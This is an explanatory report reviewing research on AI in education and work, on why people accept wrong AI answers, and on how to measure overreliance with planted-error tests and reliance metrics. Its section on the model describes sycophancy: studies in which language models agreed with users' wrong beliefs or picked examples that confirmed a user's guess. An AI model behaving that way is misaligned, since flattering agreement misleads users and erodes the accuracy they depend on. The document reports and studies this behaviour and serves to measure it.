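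In most trials where AI improved learning, it taught students instead of just giving them answers. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes an experiment in which 194 students took one lesson with a custom AI tutor and another in class over two weeks. They averaged 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The tutor had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, according to The Hechinger Report. The experiment compared the tutor with a class, so it does not show the effect of giving a chatbot to students who already attend a class.

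The gains extend beyond one course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), measured mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. In a randomised experiment on essay writing, Reyes found that learning gains persisted a week later, when students wrote without AI. Unaided essays improved more among students who had used AI to explain concepts. Students who had used it to generate text wrote better essays at first but lost that advantage without AI.

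Better coursework is poor evidence of learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which researchers randomly gave 75 students earlier access to AI support than 78 others. Earlier access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On a midterm exam without AI, the estimated effect was a loss of 2.47 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 5.60 to a gain of 0.66. The exam result is compatible with a moderate loss or no loss.

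A negative result from a full semester is harder to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer an AI tutor based on GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and recorded participation on the course website by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

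Yet only 14.63% of students ever opened the tutor, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, which reports that grades fell by 4.12 points out of 100. If the tutor harmed only its users, and the same share used it in these sections, each user must have lost about 28 points on average. That is hard to believe, because about 40% of users had only one session. Offering the tutor may have changed how instructors taught or how students used other chatbots. The instructors who offered it may also have happened to have weaker classes or grade more harshly.

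Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the paper does not support many of its main claims, and points out that only two instructors ended the term with the tool set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. The trial is a warning against introducing a tool and assuming it will help, but it provides little evidence of how an AI tutor affects the people who use it.

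Favourable results should be read with the same care. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial. Over one school year, pupils who solved at least two problems a week with an AI mathematics tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. But teachers decided which pupils got which problems, and some skipped the tutor altogether. Because pupils were not randomly assigned, those who used the tutor more may already have been keener on mathematics.

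### Skill at work

Relying on AI at work may cause experienced people to lose skills and prevent novices from acquiring them. The main evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced non-generative AI to help detect growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

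Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), HMP Global Learning Network reports. If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors would have missed growths in about 60 more people per 1,000. The study is observational, so the patients or something else at the centres may have changed.

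Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may instead have become less watchful when the AI was off, which would probably be easier to reverse. Other evidence on colonoscopy points away from a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal".

Evidence about novices comes from a stronger study design but covers a much shorter period. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz after two coding tasks, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though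 news reports often call it "17% lower". The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

The gap was widest on debugging, the skill programmers need to catch an assistant's mistakes. Programmers without AI ran into more errors as they worked, which apparently helped them understand the library, The Decoder reports. Among those who used the assistant, programmers who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ. These groups were small, and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the comparison does not prove that asking about concepts would have raised the others' scores.

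In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that a programmer who uses AI in place of practice and one who uses it to support practice can produce the same assisted output while differing in skill. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, comparing their records on an open practice site with their entry to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with contest qualification admitting programmers who use AI to support practice and excluding those who use it in place of practice, though the study is observational. A manager who wants to know whether staff are losing a skill should therefore test them without the assistant, ideally before they start using it and again some months later, alongside a group that has not used it.

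### Effort and variety

People also report that using AI changes the kind of effort they put in. A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, described in Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?*, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers with more confidence in themselves reported more. Across the survey, workers reported that their effort shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's output into their work.

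The survey does not show that anyone became worse at thinking, because it relied on people's accounts of their own thinking and did not follow them over time. It is also correlational, so workers may think less because they trust the AI, or they may trust it most on tasks that need little thought. One of the researchers, Lev Tankelevitch, said that people may review output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes, which can be a sensible use of time.

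Leaving the writing to an AI can also make different people's work more alike. Undark reports that in a small study of 54 young adults by Kosmyna and colleagues, participants who used only a language model wrote more similar essays on each topic. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, GPT-4 reduced the variety among consultants' ideas. This can happen even when nobody accepts a mistake. Each essay or idea may be good, so only someone who reads many of them will notice the similarity.

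Losing variety also makes mistakes harder to catch. If two colleagues ask the same assistant about a tax rule and get the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly worry that if hospitals and other critical services buy the same system, a shared weakness could cause failures in many places at once.

It is unclear whether people's work stays more alike after they stop using AI. Ibrahim and colleagues write that it does, but the experiment they cite, by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), found that seeing many AI ideas made a group's ideas more diverse. The studies of essays and consultants don't answer the question because they measured work that people produced with AI.

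Uniform AI output may affect even people who don't use the tool themselves. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* covers a randomised trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkey. Over 10 weeks, pupils whose teachers had an AI assistant became somewhat less motivated than other pupils. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among pupils of teachers whose classes had done worse before the trial. Alp Sungu, the lead author, suspects that uniform materials bored the pupils. The trial is evidence for the effect on motivation but not for his explanation, because the researchers neither observed lessons nor analysed the materials.

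### When losing a skill is harmless

People who use calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, but few have reason to care. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing a narrow skill like this matters less when the tool is highly reliable and errors usually do little harm. They think language models are different because they are not yet reliable across all the tasks people give them. They also fear that these models weaken broad abilities, such as critical reasoning, that people need to judge the answers. The evidence for this second concern is weaker. The experiments found worse performance at fractions, school mathematics and one programming library, which does not establish a general decline in reasoning.

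The argument about reliability depends on the error rate and the cost of an error. Suppose the company's staff can no longer catch any wrong answers, so they accept all of them instead of 80%. If 10% of answers are wrong, the weekly loss rises from $16,000 to $20,000. If only 0.1% are wrong, it rises from $160 to $200. An extra $40 a week would not pay for much practice, so the company could reasonably accept the decline in skill. But if each error cost $100,000, the same decline would add $20,000 a week even at a 0.1% error rate.

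This calculation also depends on staff always having the tool. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot to keep the skills to fly safely when it fails. Making a tool more reliable does not protect such skills, since people in the fractions experiment did worse alone after help from an AI that already had the right answers. It may even leave users with less practice at handling the rare failure.

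A related reply is that people replace old skills with more useful ones. Software engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, while getting better at designing software and directing AI agents, which carry out a series of actions such as editing files. That may be a good change for an engineer who can still recognise faulty code, but it is riskier for a novice, because Shen and Tamkin found the largest deficit in that ability.

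## Finding out why people accept wrong answers

People accept wrong answers for several reasons, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another. For example, a reminder that AI makes mistakes may help users who never suspect one, but it will not help those who have no time to check.

### When checking seems worth the effort

The most useful general explanation is that people weigh costs and benefits. Someone checks an answer when the expected gain exceeds the verification cost, which is the time and effort needed to find out whether the answer is right:

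**chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > verification cost**

Whether users check an answer depends on what they believe checking costs and saves, though they may not weigh the two consciously. In the running example, 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong and each accepted error costs $200, so the company gains from any fully reliable check that costs less than $20. An employee who believes that only 2% of answers are wrong will expect the check to save $4, and so will skip it if it costs $10. An employee who won't be held responsible for the mistake may see no gain in checking.

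The better model is wrong 5% of the time, so a check is worth at most $10 to the company as well. It can therefore be sensible for staff to check somewhat less after an upgrade, even though they then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the cost-benefit account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants identified which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When they saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. On hard mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Explanations that were easy to check also reduced overreliance.

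The researchers tried to keep trust out of these experiments by calling the system "the AI", giving it no personality and not telling participants how accurate it was. The results show that effort and reward matter, but they don't show how much a fluent chatbot changes a user's estimate of the risk. The account can also explain almost any behaviour afterwards if the analyst can guess how much effort people faced, so it is most useful when at least one of its factors can be measured or changed.

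Users describe similar reasoning. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, and 51% said they did so selectively. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they could not settle the question from their own knowledge, or when the answer seemed illogical. Some users in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped using a language model even for tasks it could do, because checking its work took too much effort. The tool saves time only if prompting, checking and repairing together take less effort than the old way of working.

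People can weigh all this sensibly and still miss errors, because they often can't tell which answers to check. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no signs of the model's uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

### Planted errors in reasoning puzzles

Much of the evidence on individual causes comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the right answer is five cents, since the bat then costs $1.05.

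In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. On each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. Participants consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, including problems on which they didn't consult it.

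Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which is adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted error was the answer many people reach alone. A participant who thought "ten cents", asked the chatbot and read "ten cents" counted as having followed it. In earlier research cited in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), people gave the tempting answer to such questions 55% of the time. The share was 41.1% in the human results for one version of the test in *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026).

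The accuracy scores give a better estimate of influence. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all problems, from 45.8% to 31.5%, and participants opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the problems for which it had a wrong answer. If unread advice had no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where they consulted it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So in about a quarter of those cases, the wrong advice led people to miss a problem they would otherwise have solved, far fewer than the four fifths in which they followed it. In most of the other cases, they would have made a mistake anyway, though not necessarily the same one.

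The same calculation for right advice gives a gain of about 46 points. People with access to the chatbot therefore did better overall (about 51%) than people without it (about 46%), even though the chatbot was wrong roughly half the time.

The 79.8% is still the right kind of figure for an accepted-error rate. But to find out how much harm a tool adds, a company would have to subtract the mistakes its staff would have made alone. The figure also doesn't prove that participants thought little about the answers. Some may have reasoned carefully, fallen for the tempting answer and taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation.

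Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Accuracy rose too, but by less, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 20 points to about 26. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers, so they probably did not notice most of them.

### The user

Trust in AI was the personal difference that most consistently predicted whether people followed the chatbot in these experiments. In Study 1, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. Trust also predicted following the chatbot in Study 2. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may also have raised their trust.

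Enjoyment of effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, had a less consistent effect. In Study 1, people who scored higher on it used the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not clearly less likely to follow it, although a link did appear when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected need for cognition to change how much explanations helped on the hardest mazes, but did not find this. They suggest that when a task is hard enough, even people who like thinking will leave it to the AI.

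Scores on a two-minute intelligence test strongly predicted resistance to wrong answers in Study 1 but not in Study 2. An employer would gain little from testing staff for either trait, because the evidence is mixed and a manager can hardly change either one.

Expertise should matter more in practice, because an expert is more likely to suspect a wrong answer and can check it faster. That fits the earlier mammogram study, in which the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting false suggestions.

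*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a literature review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), cites the Boston Consulting Group experiment as a sign that even experts may struggle to tell which tasks an AI will do badly. It also cites research by Tully, Longoni and Appel, who found that people who understand AI less are more receptive to it because they are more likely to see it as magical. These people may be the least able to catch an error and the least inclined to look for one. But the review notes that researchers have yet to study receptivity and reliance together.

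### The task

The maze results suggest that people accept more errors on harder tasks because checking takes more work. The same should apply to generated text. A reader can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, but checking that a market analysis is sound can take as long as writing a new one. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people will sometimes skip checking when it takes about as much effort as doing the task.

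The time and effort of checking can't explain every accepted error. West Midlands Police could have found out in a minute that the football match didn't exist, and it was relevant to an important decision. More likely, nobody suspected a mistake, in which case an easier way to check would not have helped.

Time pressure seems to make people less accurate on their own, but no more likely to follow wrong advice. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% in this group and 46.9% in the group with no limit. But people followed wrong advice about as often in both groups, 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

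The bigger difference was in whether people who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. In the pooled results, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's error and found the right answer in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without a limit. They rejected the error but still got the problem wrong in 13.8% of cases, about 8 points more. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the difference. Warning a hurried employee that an answer looks doubtful may therefore achieve little unless the employee also has time to find a better one.

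Time pressure did not make the chatbot less useful when it was right. Under the time limit, people who consulted it at least twice were 71.3% accurate when its advice was right, while those who used it once or never were 34.0% accurate. Because a deadline makes reliable help more valuable, people will also turn to an assistant that is unreliable.

Higher stakes lead people to check more. In Study 3, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong rather than just more suspicious.

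Two features of the experiment limit what an employer can conclude from it. Participants received the money and the feedback together, so the result does not show which of them helped. Immediate feedback is also rare at work, where a mistake may surface months later or never.

Money and feedback also improved people's reasoning without the chatbot. With them, participants solved 64.2% of problems on their own and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of about 19 points. The control group solved 42.4% and 30.7%, a gap of about 12. Wrong advice therefore seems to have lowered accuracy at least as much, relative to what people could do alone, when they had more reason to be careful. The comparison is rough because each participant attempted only one problem without the chatbot. Larger incentives at work might have different effects.

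### The model

Users may think an answer is less likely to be wrong when it is fluent. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how language models imitate experts by using citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and present invented facts in the same tone as real ones. People who give polished, specific answers often know the subject, but a language model can produce such answers whether or not the content is right. Users who judge by style will therefore be misled most when the model errs.

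Evidence from real conversations fits this only loosely. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. Users generally checked and challenged answers more when the answers showed uncertainty or referred to sources. This suggests that users scrutinise answers without such signs less, but difficult questions may lead both to hedged answers and to careful users. Developers can train models to express doubt, but the study does not show that more hedging would by itself make users check the answers that need checking.

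A human-like manner may have a similar effect to fluency. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues, on conceptual rather than experimental grounds, that when an AI system displays its reasoning step by step, people may credit it with understanding and let it make judgments that it has not shown it can make. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people can mistake personal, confident wording for accuracy, and notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues caused their results.

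At least one human-like trait may help. Pak and colleagues ran a quiz experiment, listed by Blanchard and colleagues, and concluded that a polite chatbot made users less susceptible to its hallucinations. The case against confident wording is therefore stronger than the case against a friendly manner.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A user who asks about a suspected mistake may get agreement instead of a correction. Wang and colleagues, cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), found that a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families.

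Batista and Griffiths show that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose the user sees some evidence, d₀, and forms a belief about the rule behind it, choosing each possible rule h with the probability that the evidence gives it, p(h | d₀). An unbiased assistant would take its next example, d₁, from the real world, and over many examples the user would approach the truth. A sycophantic assistant picks an example that fits the user's belief. If the user updates as though the example were independent evidence, then on average:

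**average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)**

The two sides are equal because the assistant's examples occur exactly as often as the user's existing beliefs predict. Across many users, the examples provide no new information about the world. Yet each user keeps seeing examples that fit their belief and grows more certain of it, though it is no more likely to be true than before.

The researchers tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. A typical first guess is that the numbers go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 is consistent with that guess, but 2-8-14 disproves it because it follows the real rule without going up by two.

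When the chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% did, close to the 8.4% with a version instructed to confirm people's guesses. These two versions also raised confidence by similar amounts. With a version instructed to praise participants, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the unmodified model, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery. The unmodified model's choice of examples may not be a sign of flattery either, since picking examples that illustrate a guess is a natural way to run such a game.

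In Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles, the chatbot's tempting wrong answer was often what people already believed, so it agreed with them just as a sycophantic model would. Some of the false confidence in those experiments may therefore have come from this agreement, and not only from people giving up a better answer of their own.

Users rarely object to sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated its capability and reliability 6% to 8% higher than people who had talked to a less agreeable one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the default version was accurate 59.6% of the time, while a version told to put accuracy before agreement was accurate 81.9% of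 the time. Yet human participants rated the more accurate version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the default.

Naveed and Fain found no significant differences between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of emails they revised with the AI's feedback. This does little to rule out overreliance, because the opinions were about topics with no agreed right answer, such as a four-day working week. The study does show that an organisation cannot detect sycophancy by asking users whether they like the assistant.

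### The interface and the organisation

An interface can make an answer so easy to get that people stop admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let participants decline to answer. They chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong.

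In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prepared wrong answers the model had given earlier. This time, people without AI answered "I don't know" 44% of the time, and people with AI did so 3% of the time.

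The next experiment also measured confidence. People without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People who could consult the AI rated theirs at 75.9 and got 10% right. False confidence rose much more than in the reasoning puzzles, where the chatbot was right half the time and most people had some answer of their own.

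Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether money would make people more cautious. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. At first, payment made no significant difference to how often people answered "I don't know". The next experiment added a reminder of the payment before every question. This time, payment raised the share of "I don't know" responses from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with AI. People also asked the AI less often, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27.

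Even with the reminders, people with AI answered far too often. The averages imply that they lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 3 cents. Money made people with AI somewhat more careful, but they were still far less careful than people without it.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to every question, as AI summaries now often do in search engines. Without payment, people declined to answer 35% of the questions when they saw no AI answer and 1% when they saw one. The results were almost the same when people had to ask for the AI's answer, probably because they asked nearly every time. The experiment shows that an unrequested answer can make people less likely to say "I don't know", but not that it does so more than an answer they have to request.

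Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the effect can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants did not know that. Someone who has found chatbots dependable and has little idea what colour the turtle is may reasonably expect the chatbot to do better. Under the strategy standard of appropriate reliance, accepting its answer could be the right decision. It is harder to defend confidence of 75.9 in an answer that the person had no way of judging.

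Because of how the questions were chosen, the results also don't show how often current models mislead people. The researchers put the same six questions to newer models. By their answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got fewer. All three missed the question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Nobody has tested whether people become just as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. If they do, that reluctance would do little harm on most questions but a lot on the few that the AI gets wrong.

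People may also accept wrong answers because an organisation officially backs the tool. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI advisers that organisations offer as their own, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. Customers can reasonably assume that an airline's chatbot knows the airline's rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Marketing that presents a tool as already vetted can make the problem worse by weakening any disclaimer next to it.

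However, Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of organisations' own AI advisers in real use, and they describe the effect of a branded interface as understudied. Most of the evidence they reviewed came from related settings, such as AI-assisted search and quizzes. It is therefore unknown whether people check answers from an official chatbot less than those from a general one or an ordinary web search.

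The review is most useful for diagnosis because it separates scepticism (doubting an answer), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it). A user may accept a wrong answer because they never suspected it, suspected it but did not check, checked but missed the error, or had doubts and used it anyway. The final decision alone does not show which of these happened. All 18 studies in the review's summary examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism.

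Whether people check AI output can depend as much on how they work as on the tool. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), 32.6% of students reported not verifying AI output on team assignments, compared with 12.2% on individual ones. The figure was 61.4% on the first team assignment and fell later. Team members may each have assumed that someone else would check, but the assignments may also have differed in other ways. An organisation that sends AI drafts through several people should find out what each person actually does before counting them as a separate check.

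### From symptom to likely cause

The table lists patterns a manager might find in a sample of accepted errors. An error can have several causes at once, so each entry is a first guess. A manager can test it by, for example, asking users what they did before they accepted the answer.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Users catch errors in simple answers but miss them in long or difficult ones | Checking takes too much effort, or users lack the expertise |
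| Users accept errors that a quick search would expose | They do not suspect a mistake, because they trust the tool too much or its answers sound authoritative |
| Users doubt an answer near a deadline but use it or replace it with another wrong one | Too little time to find the right answer |
| Users check work that they will have to answer for, but little else | Mistakes cost the user little, whatever they cost the organisation |
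| Wrong answers mostly repeat what the user suggested in the question | Sycophancy |
| Users answer confidently on subjects they know nothing about | An AI answer is always on screen or one click away |
| Errors get through in shared work but not in individual work | Nobody is clearly responsible for checking |
| Customers or staff accept errors from an official assistant that they would question elsewhere | Official backing, though direct evidence for this is scarce |

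## Measuring overreliance

The accepted-error rate is the hardest term in the loss formula to estimate, because checking a sample of answers doesn't show which mistakes users noticed. The usual solution is to plant errors and record how users respond to them.

### Designing a test

A basic test has six steps:

1. Pick tasks that people really give the assistant and that an expert can mark.
2. Prepare the AI outputs and plant errors of known kinds in some of them.
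3. Where possible, ask participants for their own answer before they see the AI's.
4. Show them the AI output.
5. Record the final answer, the time taken and any checking, such as opening a source or running a search.
6. Randomly assign some participants to do the same tasks without AI.

The tasks should differ in how users can check the answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used three such tasks in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Participants could judge a ranking of survival equipment from general knowledge, check a summary of a scientific article against the article, and check a travel plan for Copenhagen with a web search. If every error in a test contradicts a document on the screen, the results will reveal little about overreliance on answers that staff can check only by looking elsewhere.

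The planted errors should also include different kinds, such as wrong figures, invented sources and missing conditions, because people may catch some more easily than others. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared content categories this way. The assistant's own past mistakes are probably the best errors to plant, because mistakes a researcher makes up may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Liu and colleagues concede that planted misinformation does not fully reproduce the errors models make naturally.

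Asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's shows whether the AI changed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this order. But people rarely write down a guess before asking a chatbot about a tax rule, for example, and doing so may make them read the AI's answer more critically. Testers can check for this effect by showing a random half of the participants the AI's answer straight away. Writing a long report in full before seeing the AI's version would take too much work, so for that task the comparison has to come from a group that works without AI.

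People can check an answer and still miss the error, so the tester should log the check and also ask what the participant found. The best time to ask is after the last task, because a question halfway through would alert people to look for mistakes.

The result is more precise when more errors are planted. If participants in the running example accept 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the accepted-error rate runs from about 71% to 87%, which puts the company's weekly loss between about $14,000 and $17,000. The uncertainty is greater if the 100 errors went to only a few people, because one careless participant could account for many of the accepted errors. The company can also run the same test with and without a proposed measure, such as a warning, to help decide whether to keep it.

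### Metrics for answers that are right or wrong

The simplest metric is the accepted-error rate, or how often people agree with wrong advice. It doesn't require testers to collect people's answers before showing them the advice. Testers should report it separately from agreement with right advice, because a score that combines the two can improve even when people accept wrong advice as often as before. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations improved the combined score, but participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

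The switch fraction is the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the AI's. It measures the AI's influence better than agreement does because it leaves out people who already had the same answer. However, it counts a switch from wrong to right the same as a switch from right to wrong.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's figure:

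**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)**

If a manager expects a project to take 200 hours, the AI estimates 300 and the manager settles on 275, the weight of advice is 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75. If the project then takes 210 hours, the advice increased the manager's error from 10 hours to 65. If it takes 300, the advice reduced the error from 100 hours to 25. The weight is 0.75 in both cases, so it measures how much the manager relied on the advice but not whether that reliance was appropriate. It is also undefined when the manager's first estimate equals the AI's.

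Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that separate good switches from bad ones:

**relative AI reliance = cases where the user starts wrong, gets right advice and ends right ÷ all cases where the user starts wrong and gets right advice**

**relative self-reliance = cases where the user starts right, gets wrong advice and ends right ÷ all cases where the user starts right and gets wrong advice**

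Both ratios exclude cases in which the user and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They need to be reported together because a person who adopts every AI answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while a person who ignores the AI scores the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Reporting only the first result would make the examples look purely helpful.

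Passi and colleagues attribute this approach to Schemmer and colleagues but describe the measurements differently, as the percentage of correct outputs that people agree with and the percentage of incorrect outputs that they disagree with. These percentages include the cases that the original ratios leave out, so the two versions can give very different results.

### A worked example

Suppose that people answer 200 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 100 questions and wrong on the other 100.

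| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |

When the advice is right, 30 of the 40 people who start with a wrong answer switch to the right one, so relative AI reliance is 75%. When the advice is wrong, 24 of the 60 who start with a right answer keep it, so relative self-reliance is 40%. Under the wording in Passi and colleagues' review, the same results would be 90% agreement with right advice and 24% disagreement with wrong advice. The switch fraction is 66 out of 200, or 33%, and more than half of those switches are from a right answer to a wrong one.

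The accepted-error rate is 76%, because people end up with the AI's wrong answer in 36 + 40 of 100 trials. When calculating relative self-reliance, Schemmer and colleagues exclude the 40 trials in which the person and the AI are both wrong from the start, because the AI merely confirmed what the person thought. That is reasonable for measuring how much the AI misleads people, but an organisation suffers the consequences of the mistake either way. The ratio would also fail to detect a sycophantic assistant that did harm only by repeating users' own errors.

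Researchers have not settled on one way to measure overreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 counted every accepted wrong answer as overreliance and 10 used the newer ratios. The other two classified each outcome by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. Two papers may therefore report very different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

Overall accuracy in the example is (90 + 24) ÷ 200, or 57%, compared with 60% for the first answers. The AI seems to make people slightly worse. But it is wrong half the time in this test, and a real assistant may be right 90% of the time. Reweighting the results to that rate gives:

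**0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 24% = 83.4%**

People with the AI now do far better than they would alone, but still worse than the AI, which is right 90% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. People who behave as in this example would meet that standard only if the AI were right between about 55% and 71% of the time.

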